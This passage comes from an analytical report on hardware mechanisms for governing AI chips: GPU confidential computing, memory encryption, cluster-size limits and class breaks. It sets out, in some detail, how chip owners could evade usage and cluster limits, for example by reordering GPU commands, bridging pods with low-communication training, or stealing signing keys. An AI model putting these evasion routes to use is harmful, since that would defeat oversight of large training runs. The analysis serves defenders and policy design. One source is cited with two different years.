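The researchers used the encodings of 1,588 command types from Nvidia's development kit to decode the commands in their log that were sent to the GSP, the processor that manages the accelerator's resources. They then examined the buffer as a hostile host would see it. The commands' contents were unreadable, but most of the information that organizes the queue was not encrypted, so an observer could see when the driver sent commands and sometimes infer their type.

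A host that controls the buffer can also change the markers that show which message comes next. Gu and colleagues conclude that the host could then make the accelerator skip, repeat or reorder commands, even if the host can't decrypt them, but they do not report doing this on a running accelerator. If the command queue uses the receiver's count that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, a repeated or misplaced command should fail to decrypt, and the host could only cause disruption.

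The team also logged all 4,394 memory transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) between the driver and the GSP during the life of one virtual machine. The data stayed encrypted, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so somebody timing them could tell large transfers from small ones.

The driver signs the commands that wipe memory, so the host cannot alter them. But the message reporting that the memory is clean has no protection, because SEC2, the security processor that does the wiping, can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. A hostile host could therefore tamper with that message.

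Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information as well as the commands. They also recommend either making all transfers take the same amount of time or adding random delays. They reported their findings to Nvidia before publication.

The tests covered one H100 at a time, on a server with AMD processors and with two versions of Nvidia's driver. They could not show how Nvidia protects CUDA traffic because the relevant code is closed-source. Programs use CUDA to send work to an accelerator, so the evidence is weakest for the traffic that carries the AI computation.

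For governance, the leaks matter less than the possible reordering, because an owner who runs the virtual machine can read the commands anyway. Suppose a rule requires the driver to send a command that starts the meter and then one that runs the job. A host can defeat the rule by dropping the first command, even if every command that arrives has a valid signature. The accelerator should refuse to run any job while the meter is off, so that the rule doesn't depend on the host delivering every command in order.

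### Server memory and on-package memory

Ordinary server memory sits on removable modules, and its wiring runs across the circuit board, so an owner can get at it without opening a chip. Host processors can encrypt this memory, but Intel (2026), in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, sets out how much that leaves uncovered. Intel offers a basic mode and a stronger one that adds an integrity code to each 64-byte line of memory. It expects both to protect confidentiality, integrity and freshness against hostile software. Physical attackers are another matter:

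| Property | Basic mode, physical attack | Stronger mode, physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | None | Partial |
| Freshness | None | None |

Encryption keeps the data only partly confidential because the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted value under a given key. An attacker who watches the memory over time can notice repeats and work out what some of them mean, which is how the 2025 research exposed hosts' attestation keys. Intel suggests that software could mix in new random values on each write, which would require extra storage.

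The lack of a freshness check is worse for a usage limit, because an attacker who controls the memory could restore an old encrypted value, such as a license balance, along with its old integrity code, and the processor would accept it.

Fixing this for all of a server's memory adds a lot of overhead because the processor has to track the latest version of every line. One terabyte contains about 16 billion lines of 64 bytes. An 8-byte counter for each would take 125 gigabytes, and the counters would need protection too. Designers can arrange the counters in a tree so that the processor has to hold only the top value, but then memory accesses need extra checks. Protecting only the few values that need freshness, such as the saved balance in the example, adds much less overhead.

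On-package memory is hard to reach without destroying the package, but current data-center accelerators probably do not encrypt it. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that in both the H100's generation and Blackwell, the hardware controls which code may read this memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because encrypting every access would add too much overhead. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell's B100 introduced encryption for this memory.

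*CloakLM* (2025) is probably right, although it doesn't include a test of a B100 in confidential mode because no cloud company offered one. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list encryption of memory traffic for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell product with its memory chips outside the package, but not for the B200, which has its memory inside. Nvidia seems to have decided that the package protects the B200's memory traffic well enough, while the RTX PRO 6000 needs encryption.

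Server memory can stay outside the boundary if it holds only data that the accelerator will check again, including for freshness. On-package memory has to be inside because only the package protects its contents.

### The management controller

A server's management controller has its own processor, memory and network connection. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a technician who logs in to it can use the host as if sitting at its keyboard, update firmware and switch the power. The technician can also list the accelerators and read their temperatures and performance counters. They call the effects potentially catastrophic if the wrong person gets access, and in chip governance that person may be the owner.

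Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators block the controller from reaching a customer's data and limit it to basic information about the card's health. Confidential mode also disables a debugging port that engineers use to look inside chips. These measures protect a cloud customer's secrets, but an owner can turn confidential mode off, so a usage limit would need the port closed in every mode.

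The controller's powers need different treatment depending on what they affect:

- **Firmware updates** are safe to leave with the controller if the accelerator checks the signature and version itself.
- **Settings** can go into the signed attestation report. Nvidia does this with a developer mode that reopens the performance counters, and an accelerator in that mode fails attestation. A report is enough for verification, but to enforce a limit the chip must refuse to run with a forbidden setting.
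- **Power and resets** have no cryptographic remedy. The chip has to come back from every restart without any allowance it has already spent.

With these precautions, the controller can stay outside the boundary, and an attacker who takes it over gains little more than the ability to switch the accelerator off. That would change if a server let its controller adjust the running accelerator's voltage or clock, because incorrect settings can make a signature check malfunction.

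### What encryption costs

If cryptography is to replace walls around the cables and memory, it has to keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimated the cost for an H100 with 256-bit encryption. The algorithm applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they round to 50. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75 operations per byte. They compared this with the H100's rated speed of 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations per second:

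share of computing = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

| Traffic | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between accelerators (NVLink) | 900 billion | 6.75 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 3.4% |
| On-package memory | 3,000 billion | 2.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 11.4% |
| Link to the host | 128 billion | 9.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.5% |

The formula for the host link repeats the 3,000 billion from the memory calculation, but the printed answer of about 0.5% is correct for 128 billion.

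Petrie and Aarne say this is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The H100's rated speed is for matrix multiplication, and the circuits that do it are not suited to encryption, so running the encryption on the existing computing units could take up much more of the chip's capacity than the percentages indicate. The percentages are better read as a rough guide to how much extra circuitry a chip would need.

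Dedicated encryption circuits avoid taking time from the computing units. They are already common in storage drives and network cards, and Petrie and Aarne cite network cards that handle up to 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. At that rate, an H100's links to other accelerators would need the equivalent of nine such cards, and its on-package memory would need 30. Encryption can add almost no delay, because the circuit can do most of the work before the data arrive and then combine the result with the data in one quick step.

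The H100 leaves traffic between accelerators unencrypted for performance reasons, but Blackwell encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared runs with and without confidential computing on the same server with eight B200s. Encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers between accelerators by 11% to 18%, and small writes took about four times as long, but the accelerators' computing speed hardly changed.

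The overall slowdown depended on how much the accelerators had to communicate. A well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its speed when running a finished model, and 10% to 13% when training one on eight accelerators. Poor configurations lost 30% to 40%, mostly through avoidable software problems. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in low figures, but Nvidia reports a similar best case, with confidential inference reaching up to 98% of normal performance. The training slowdown matters more for governance, and it is large enough for a developer to notice.

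The host link was the slowest in these tests, although Petrie and Aarne's estimate suggests that encrypting it adds the least overhead. Large transfers ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second with encryption, compared with about 52 without it. The accelerator encrypts data in dedicated circuits, but the host does it in software, using a single processor core for each accelerator. Newer hosts that encrypt the link in hardware should avoid much of this slowdown.

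The computation needed for encryption is still a serious obstacle for memory. VentureBeat lists about 8 terabytes per second of on-package memory traffic for a Blackwell accelerator and 22 for Rubin. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting Rubin's memory traffic would take 1.65 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or 83% of an H100's capacity. Rubin is much faster than an H100, so encryption would use a smaller share of Rubin's capacity. The load still helps explain why Nvidia relies on the package to protect memory, and protecting against replay would add to it.

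Petrie and Aarne suggest a cheaper option for integrity, which is to authenticate only an unpredictable sample of the traffic. If the chip checks a fraction *p* of the blocks and an attacker alters *k* of them, the chance that the attacker escapes notice is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If an attacker altered 500 blocks, checking 1% of the traffic would miss all of them only 0.7% of the time. This could work well for a training run's bulk data if cheating required altering many blocks. It would be useless for licenses, because an attacker needs to get only one forged license past the check.

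## What must an attacker control to get around limits on linking chips?

Encryption can also restrict which accelerators work together. If an accelerator encrypts everything it sends and only approved partners have the key, an unapproved chip on the same network can't use the data it receives. Several proposals for limiting cluster size build on this idea. They face a problem that licensing doesn't, because they must limit how thousands of chips are grouped, whereas a license covers only one chip.

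### Who can see the cluster

An accelerator can monitor its own work, but Petrie and Aarne point out that each chip in a distributed job may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication. The host can detect only its own server's cards and ports, and network cards and switches can detect only their neighbors.

Management software can monitor the largest part of a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues give three Nvidia examples: NCCL, which programs use to exchange data between accelerators; UFM, which manages the network; and DCGM, which monitors accelerators across a cluster. An honest operator could use these tools to collect much of the information a regulator wants. But they run on the owner's computers, so a dishonest owner could make them report a smaller cluster. Data centers also use different network layouts and suppliers, so one reporting tool may not work everywhere.

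A limit on each chip's connections can fail to limit the size of the cluster. If each chip may exchange data with at most eight others, ten thousand chips could still form a ring in which each exchanges data with only two neighbors, and rings are a common way of combining results during training. To limit the whole cluster, either the chips must all hold the same complete list of members, or someone outside must keep that list.

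### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

A fixed set is a closed list of chips, with fast links inside a pod and slow links to the outside. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described this arrangement early on and left the right speed for the outside links as a research question.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a hardware root of trust could protect the pod's list, and that the chips could test for unauthorized changes and shut down if they find any. An attacker who controls that root of trust can add chips to the pod.

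Chip failures complicate keeping a closed list of the chips in a pod. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 hours of accelerator use. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure roughly every 16 days. Some failures need only a repair, but others need a new chip, and whoever can authorize a replacement can also enlarge the pod.

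With an adjustable cap, each chip checks a partner's cryptographic identity before exchanging data and limits how many partners it accepts. An attacker could target the stored limit, the identity check or the key the regulator uses to authorize changes. Because the cap only limits each chip's own partners, it also needs a membership list to prevent many chips from being linked in a ring.

An owner could block a message that lowers the cap, just as they could block an "off" command, so a high cap should expire unless the regulator renews it.

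*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a version of these limits for chips already in use. Special network equipment would connect each pod to the outside at either 400 gigabits per second or 1 megabit per second, with a physical switch that inspectors and cameras could check. MIRI estimates that this version would take one to two years to develop, compared with three to five for limits built into chips.

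The MIRI design doesn't rely on the chip to enforce anything, but the whole pod has to be secured. An attacker who controls the network equipment can restore the fast connection, and one who hides a radio in the pod can bypass that equipment. To block hidden radios, the report suggests putting pods in Faraday cages, which are metal enclosures that stop radio signals.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

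Petrie and Aarne's protocol uses the guarantee processor beside each accelerator to control who can read its traffic:

1. The operator declares a network graph, which lists the devices by identity number and shows which may send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It obtains their public keys. In one version, an outside governance system supplies the keys with an approval certificate, and can limit the connection's speed or duration. In the other, the processor looks up the keys in a local table.
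4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts copies of the session key with the approved receivers' public keys and sends them out.
6. Each receiver decrypts the session keys it has been sent. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with the senders.
7. It loads the approved session keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

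The slower public-key cryptography is needed mainly during setup. After that, the session keys protect the traffic at high speed.

| Key | Where it sits | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Device's private key | Guarantee processor | Another machine can take the device's place and receive its session keys |
| Other devices' public keys | Governance system or local table | By substituting their own public key, the attacker receives session keys |
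| Key that signs approvals | Governance system | Approval for a cluster of any size |
| Sender's session key | Sender's encryption circuit and every receiver's decryption circuit | The ability to read or forge that sender's traffic |

The governance system has information on the whole declared cluster, so it is the natural place to enforce a size limit. It is also a single point of failure, because {approval key} is a minimal cut set for every cluster the system governs, meaning that an attacker who controls that key alone can bypass the limit.

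The local table avoids this, but then no outside party compares the graphs. An owner could give each chip in the ring a different graph containing only that chip and its two neighbors. The chips could prevent this by refusing to exchange keys unless their graphs matched, but the seven steps don't include such a check. The table must also be genuine. For international use, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare the tables.

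### Switches and shared keys

A switch that only forwards encrypted traffic can stay outside the protected boundary. It can drop data or send it to the wrong place, but it can't read the data or add a member to the cluster.

Some switches also compute, such as those with Nvidia's SHARP technology, which combine data from many accelerators as it passes through to reduce traffic. A switch must be able to read data to combine it, so Petrie and Aarne would make computing switches full members of the protocol, with their own guarantee processors and keys. The boundary must then include these switches. A compromised computing switch would be especially useful to an attacker because it may already hold the combined result that another cluster needs.

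Petrie and Aarne's design gives each sender one session key for all its receivers, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. If 1,000 devices all communicate with each other, this takes 1,000 session keys. If each sender used a separate key for each receiver, it would take 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 keys.

The drawback is that each device holds the session key of every device that sends to it. In the 1,000-device example, an attacker who compromises one device gets the other 999 session keys. With access to the network, they can read all the encrypted traffic and forge messages from any sender. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of what they have sent, using private keys that never leave their devices. This would expose forgeries but wouldn't stop the attacker from reading the traffic.

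Separate keys would contain a spy better, but they wouldn't stop an owner from evading a size limit. The owner writes the training program and can have every chip in the pod send its results to the compromised chip through approved connections.

### Bridges between clusters

In data-parallel training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the groups then average their changes. A developer with two supposedly separate clusters could train one model on both if something carried these changes between them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could do this, which would make link limits much easier to defeat than a mechanism that has to be broken on every chip.

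An owner with 100,000 accelerators in 100 pods of 1,000 would have to defeat a usage limit 100,000 times to remove it from all of them. Joining the pods would take one compromised accelerator in each, or 100 in total. With pods of 128, the owner would need about 780. Smaller pods therefore make the attack harder, but even at 128 the owner has to compromise fewer than 1% of the accelerators, and smaller pods also restrict honest users.

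The bridge has to be fast enough, though. If a model has *N* parameters of *b* bytes each, and the clusters exchange updates every *H* training steps of *t* seconds, the traffic in each direction is

rate = *N* × *b* / (*c* × *H* × *t*)

where *c* is how many times smaller compression makes the update. The MIRI report uses Llama 3.1 405B as its example, with 405 billion parameters, 2 bytes for each and a step every 6.2 seconds. The same assumptions give these average rates for one pod:

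| Steps between exchanges | Time between exchanges | No compression | 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s | 1.3 GB/s |
| 10 | 1 minute | 13 GB/s | 131 MB/s |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 1.3 GB/s | 13 MB/s |
| 500 | 52 minutes | 261 MB/s | 2.6 MB/s |

An 800-gigabit network card carries 100 GB/s, which is not quite enough for an uncompressed exchange at every step. If the exchange happens only every tenth step, one card has plenty of capacity. If it happens every 100 steps and the data is compressed 100-fold, the bridge needs about 105 megabits per second, which a good home internet connection can provide.

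### Training with little communication

The lower rows of the table are useful to an attacker only if training still works with such rare and compressed updates. The best-known method for training with rare updates is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares only the overall change. In early experiments, a model with 150 million parameters performed about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as it did with ordinary training. In a later test, a model with 1.1 billion parameters performed slightly worse than with ordinary training at 125 steps between exchanges, and worse again at 500.

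More recent training runs are much larger. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet. Its developers compressed updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the hardware spent 94.5% of its time computing. The model matched Llama 2 70B. Its training took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 200 times fewer than the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in several regulations.

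*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a training method that doesn't require sites to stay synchronized. A central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready and lets the others catch up. In a simulation of 2.4 million failure-prone chips, splitting the work among 16 independent groups kept 86% of the computing time productive, compared with 40% for one tightly linked group. The team ran actual training on only thousands of chips, and model quality was comparable to that from ordinary training. An attacker using this method could train over a slow or unreliable bridge between sites, and losing one site to inspectors would not necessarily stop the run.

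Rahman simulated a developer who splits a training run among sites with no more computing power than 16 H100s each. This is the cheapest hardware in the simulation for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, after allowing for the inefficiency of distributed training:

| Connection speed per site | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in well-planned centralized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | $2.79 billion | 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
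| 30 megabits per second | 168 | $119 million | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | $13 million | 5.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |

The last column is lower than 10<sup>25</sup> mainly because small sites can't hold a model as large as the developer would ideally train. Rahman estimates that training over 100-megabit-per-second connections costs about three times as much as centralized training, which a determined developer could afford. Reducing the speed to 10 megabits per second raises the cost about 90-fold. Pods larger than Rahman's sites would probably make evasion cheaper, since they can hold larger models and fewer copies have to be kept in sync.

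These are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the largest simulated runs are far larger. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10<sup>26</sup> operations quite uncertain.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the long-term value of fixed sets increasingly questionable. Rahman is more hopeful, writing that a fixed set built into chips would directly block the communication DiLoCo needs. That seems too optimistic if the fixed set restricts only fast links, because Rahman's simulation shows that DiLoCo can run over slow ones. If a pod may send 100 megabits per second to the outside for ordinary business, the owner can send model updates over that connection. The owner then doesn't need to compromise an accelerator, and {host software}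 becomes a minimal cut set.

A limit of 1 megabit per second is much harder to get around. The MIRI report sets the limit there because a pod of 128 H100s running Llama needs only about 85 kilobytes per second for text, and the limit allows 125. A Llama update compressed 146-fold, to about 5.5 gigabytes, would still take 12 hours to send. The pod would complete over 7,000 steps in that time, far more than the 500 in the early experiments. A developer could narrow this gap with a smaller model and better compression.

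Splitting the model's layers among the pods, instead of copying the whole model to each one, doesn't help the attacker much. The MIRI report estimates that the same limit would allow 12.5 tokens (pieces of text) per second through such a chain, or 1,250 with a generous allowance for compression. By comparison, Llama's training processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

Low-communication training can probably get around limits of about 100 megabits per second, but not yet limits of about 1 megabit per second. The lower limit would hinder honest users, who would need 75 days to load Llama into a pod, so the MIRI report would allow an occasional fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours. Owners could also use these connections to exchange training updates, but only about once every 28,000 steps. Pods that produce images or video would need a higher limit or closer supervision.

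### The route through the host

O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner could send data between accelerators through the host instead of over their direct links, and from the host to accelerators in other servers. If the limit covers only the direct links, the owner needs to control only the host and its network card, which they already do.

This route is slower, which seriously hampers ordinary training. O'Gara and colleagues suggest slowing it further by adding delay to the host link. Adding one second to every 6.2-second step would slow training by about 16%. But if the clusters exchange updates only every 100 steps, the same delay adds less than 0.2% to training time. Rahman likewise found that delay has no significant effect on the DiLoCo training method, because sending an update takes far longer than waiting for a reply.

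Limiting the amount of data would work better. An H100's host link can carry 128 GB/s, about 10,000 times what the compressed bridge in the example needs, so the limit would have to be very low. The MIRI report suggests setting separate limits for each direction, so the low limit could apply mostly to outgoing data. Models could then load at full speed, and text generation needs to send out only about 17 kilobytes per second per pod. A bridge has to send as well as receive, so the outgoing limit would still block it. However, an honest developer who trained a large model inside the pod would have trouble getting it out.

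Encrypting the host link so that only approved accelerators can read the data would also block the route, but the owner must be able to read their model's answers. Some readable data must therefore leave the pod, and a chip can't easily distinguish an answer from a disguised piece of a model update. A limit on data volume doesn't require the chip to make that distinction.

Combining a link rule on the accelerator with a volume limit in separate network equipment would help against bridges. For each pod, an attacker would then have to control both the link rule and the network equipment, rather than just one of them, provided that the equipment covers every connection, including the host's.

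### The links Nvidia encrypts

Nvidia's recent accelerators already have some of the hardware that an encrypted cluster needs, but the H100 doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic. In eight-GPU systems, Nvidia therefore includes the four switches in the trusted set and attests their configuration along with the GPUs'. Anyone who controls one of those switches can access unencrypted data.

Blackwell has dedicated circuits for NVLink encryption. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says HGX B200 and B300 systems support this encryption across up to eight GPUs. In a developer forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirmed it was working on eight-GPU B200 systems with version 590 of the driver.

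Vera Rubin extends encryption to every bus in its 72-GPU rack, according to StorageReview. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would contain almost 1,400 such racks, and encryption within each rack does not show how the links between racks are protected.

The owner probably can't read the keys directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the keys for the virtual machine and GPU memory are in slots that the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) cannot access. The system destroys these keys when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets. Their paper doesn't describe how the GPUs agree on keys for NVLink.

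A cluster limit depends more on who decides which chips receive a key than on whether an attacker can steal one. On Nvidia's systems, the operator assigns GPUs to a virtual machine and turns confidential mode on or off. An owner can therefore connect more chips without stealing a key, within what the product supports. To use this encryption for governance, Nvidia would have to make it mandatory and leave the choice of which chips can join a cluster to something the owner doesn't control, such as the guarantee processor or the outside governance system in Petrie and Aarne's protocol.

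## Does one successful attack unlock one chip or all of them?

A list of minimal cut sets shows what an attacker must control to defeat a mechanism on one accelerator. Frontier training takes thousands of accelerators, so it also matters how much of the attack has to be repeated for each one. If an owner has 10,000 chips, altering one chip's die to remove its usage limit leaves the other 9,999 limited, but stealing the key that signs licenses lets all 10,000 run without permission.

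### A fixed cost and a cost per chip

A simple model splits the attacker's cost into two parts:

total cost = *F* + *c* × *n*

The attacker pays *F* once, for things like research, special tools and practice chips, and then pays *c* for each of the *n* chips attacked.

ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, makes nearly the same distinction. "Identification" is the effort of working out an attack and demonstrating it, and "exploitation" is the effort of repeating it on another card from written instructions. The guidance gives more weight to time spent on repetition, with more than a month scoring 5 points for identification and 8 for exploitation. But it adds the two scores only once, no matter how many cards there are, so a regulator can't work out from a good rating what 10,000 attacks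 would cost.

Suppose an attacker must spend $5 million to work out how to defeat a usage limit, then $100 per chip to repeat the attack. The designer can make only one improvement, which would add either $20 million to the one-time cost or $5,000 to the cost per chip. These figures are illustrative.

| Chips attacked | No improvement | One-time barrier | Per-chip barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5.01 million | $25.01 million | $5.51 million |
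| 4,000 | $5.4 million | $25.4 million | $25.4 million |
| 10,000 | $6 million | $26 million | $56 million |
| 100,000 | $15 million | $35 million | $515 million |

An obstacle that costs an attacker $5,000 per chip adds $50 million at 10,000 chips, two and a half times as much as a one-time $20 million obstacle. Below 4,000 chips, the one-time obstacle costs the attacker more. That may be the case for link limits, because an attacker might need only about 100 bridge devices to connect a large cluster.

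Unreliable attacks also raise *c*. If each attempt costs $1,000 and one in five destroys a $30,000 accelerator, each success costs an average of ($1,000 + 0.2 × $30,000) / 0.8 = $8,750. If each chip takes a specialist team one day, 10,000 chips would take one team 27 years, or ten teams almost three. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator has a working life of around three years, so the first chips would be close to obsolete by the time ten teams finished the last.

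The real value of *c* is the main unknown. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current tamper-resistant enclosures, but say the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate. Petrie wants off-switches to protect groups of 10,000 or more chips, mainly against a covert project with perhaps $1 billion to spend. If *F* were zero, *c* would have to exceed $100,000 to put 10,000 chips beyond that budget.

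The model also changes which cut set is cheapest. If component *i* costs *F<sub>i</sub>* once and *c<sub>i</sub>* per chip, the cost of defeating *n* chips is

cost(*n*) = min<sub>*S*</sub> Σ<sub>*i* ∈ *S*</sub> (*F<sub>i</sub>* + *c<sub>i</sub>* × *n*)

With the per-chip barrier in place, attacking 10,000 chips directly costs $56 million. If stealing the license issuer's key costs $30 million, the attacker will steal the key instead, and further hardening of the chip is wasted until stealing the key costs more.

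### Class breaks

Security engineers call an attack that defeats every device of the same design a class break. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) explains the idea with door locks. Picking mechanical locks takes skill and time, and each lock must be picked separately. But a flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let an attacker make one card that opens every door. Schneier compares class breaks to floods, which hit the whole town or nobody, rather than burglaries, which hit a few houses a year. He adds that the problem is worse than this comparison suggests, because attackers actively search for class breaks.

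In the cost model, a class break is an attack with *c* close to zero. ENISA applies the same logic. If an evaluator extracts a master key shared by all the cards, the attack receives no exploitation points, because the instructions for the next attacker can include the key.

| Component | Where it is | What one success gives the attacker | Work left for each further chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | Chipmaker's signing system | Altered firmware that every chip trusting the key will run | Installing the firmware |
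| License issuer's key | Regulator or its contractor | Valid licenses for every chip that trusts the key | Loading a license |
| Verifier's reference data | Verification service | Approval for altered firmware or invented chips | Almost none |
| Shared firmware flaw | Every chip running that version | Control of the firmware | Using the flaw again |
| Secret common to many chips | Each of those chips | The secret for all of them | Almost none |
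| Flaw inserted in the design | Every chip made from it | A hidden way around the mechanism | Using the flaw again |
| Unique device key | Fuses on one die | False claims in that chip's name | Extracting another key |
| Altered circuit | One die | A lifted limit on that chip | Altering another die |

The signing key, the issuer's key and the verifier's reference data are kept off the accelerator, so no enclosure around it protects them. Someone who stole a key from a distant office could compromise every chip, however well each one is sealed.

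An attacker who can change the code before the chipmaker signs it may not need to steal a signing key. The computers engineers use to write and build firmware therefore also need protection. A chipmaker can also cause a class break by accident, as Nvidia did when it released a driver that undid the company's own mining limiter.

### Flaws added during design or manufacture

Someone in the supply chain could add a hidden flaw before the chip reaches its owner. If the flaw is in the design, every chip made from that design has it. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and imaging their circuits to look for unauthorized changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes similar checks by international inspectors, who would review the designs, test a few randomly chosen chips and repeat such tests throughout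 development.

Inspecting a small sample of chips can be enough to find a design flaw, because every chip with that design contains it. But the flaw is hard to recognize among the 80 billion transistors of a chip like the H100. O'Gara and colleagues note that as chips grow more complex, precise physical attacks become harder, but so does finding hidden changes. If a factory altered only some of the chips, inspectors would also need a sample large enough to include an altered one.

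As another defense, Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on all three and following the majority. A dishonest manufacturer would then need a second manufacturer to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that adding manufacturers may make it easier for one bad processor to sabotage legitimate use. The vote also doesn't catch a mistake in the instructions, because all three processors would repeat it.

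Thieves could also divert accelerators before anyone fits the guarantee processor. They wouldn't have to defeat the protection, but they would have to steal every chip they want, so this isn't a class break.

### Rohlf's objection

Chris Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, made the best-known argument that class breaks could ruin hardware-enabled governance. Responding to the early proposals from RAND and CNAS, he argued that defeating the mechanism must be extremely costly and that the attacker's cost must grow at least in proportion to the number of devices.

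Rohlf argues that if every chip has the same firmware bug, an attacker who finds it can bypass the mechanism cheaply on all of them. If the attacker instead has to extract a different cryptographic key from each chip with custom hardware, the attack could cost much more. He expects a state to obtain the firmware, study it for bugs and try to steal the source code, so he thinks designers should assume that an adversary will find and use any flaw that exists.

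When a developer fixes a flaw in ordinary software, most users install the fix, but an adversary who holds the chips wants the flaw to stay. Rohlf concludes that a mechanism has to be "near perfect" to have long-term value, even if chips need licenses from an online service.

He also warns that the mechanism offers no protection if comparable chips without it are available, because the adversary will use those instead. Raising *c* therefore adds no protection once unlocking a chip costs more than getting an unrestricted one.

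Rohlf's "near perfect" standard is right for the parts that all the chips share, since one failure there exposes every chip. It is too strong for the whole mechanism, because the policy can still work with imperfect protection on each chip if an attacker has to spend $50,000 on every one.

### Replies, and what they leave open

Quorum signing requires several independent parties to approve a signature, so an attacker can't forge one with a single stolen key. Petrie proposes it for licenses, and Petrie and Aarne want to require a minimum number of members of a pre-selected group to approve firmware updates. Suppose any three of five signers can approve a license, and each signer's key has an independent 10% chance of being stolen during the chips' lifetime. The chance that an attacker obtains at least three keys is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a system with one key.

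However, the thefts may not be independent. If all five signers keep their keys in the same model of security device, a flaw in that device could expose all five keys. A quorum can also approve a buggy release in good faith, and three of the five signers could stop every chip by refusing to sign. Ansari found no prototype of a related scheme in which several parties must approve a training run. How such a scheme would manage keys or handle an unresponsive signer was also unsettled.

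Petrie also suggests giving different batches of chips different license keys. If each key covers 1,000 chips, an attacker with 10,000 chips from ten batches needs ten keys. This helps only if the issuer stores the keys separately, because ten keys in one vault are little harder to steal than one. Using different keys may also complicate manufacturing, because Petrie's design builds the public key into the circuit, so small batches with different keys would probably need different masks. Writing the key into one-time memory after manufacture would be more flexible, but Petrie avoids this because someone could then write the wrong key.

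Unique secrets on each chip mean that extracting one doesn't reveal the others. But an attacker who extracts one secret also learns the method, and may be able to repeat it cheaply on other chips. If the method needs only software, *c* could be a few dollars even though every secret is different. An attacker might also steal all the secrets at once. In one of Petrie's variants, each chip shares secret keys with the license issuer, so anyone who copied the issuer's records could make licenses for every chip.

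Rollback protection partly addresses Rohlf's point about patching, because a chip that has accepted a fix can't go back to the flawed version. For attestation, AMD's server processors also derive a different signing key for each firmware version, and old firmware can't compute the newer keys. A verifier can therefore require a signature from the fixed version, which an owner who refuses the update can't produce.

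This safeguard depends on a root secret in the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that an attacker who controlled the security processor in one older AMD generation could extract that secret using software alone, then forge reports for any firmware version. The attack involves fixed boot code, which can't be patched. Each chip had a different secret, so even unique secrets may not be expensive to extract.

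A regulator could also refuse new licenses for chips whose owners haven't installed a fix. That would pressure owners who still need licenses, but not those who have already used the flaw to remove the license check.

New chip generations can limit the damage from a class break. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if each generation fixes the last one's flaws, attackers have to start again every two or three years. They also suggest varying the designs so that one break affects only a fraction of the chips. In the cost model, the attacker pays *F* again for each new design. But chips already unlocked stay unlocked, and even a one-time cost of $100 million is only $100 per chip when spread over a generation of a million chips.

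### What inspection adds

The cost model so far leaves out the risk of getting caught. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspectors requesting a random sample of chips by identifier, then checking them for tampering once the operator provides access. The visits would often be at random times and on short notice to prevent cover-ups.

If a fraction *f* of the chips has been altered and inspectors examine *m* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

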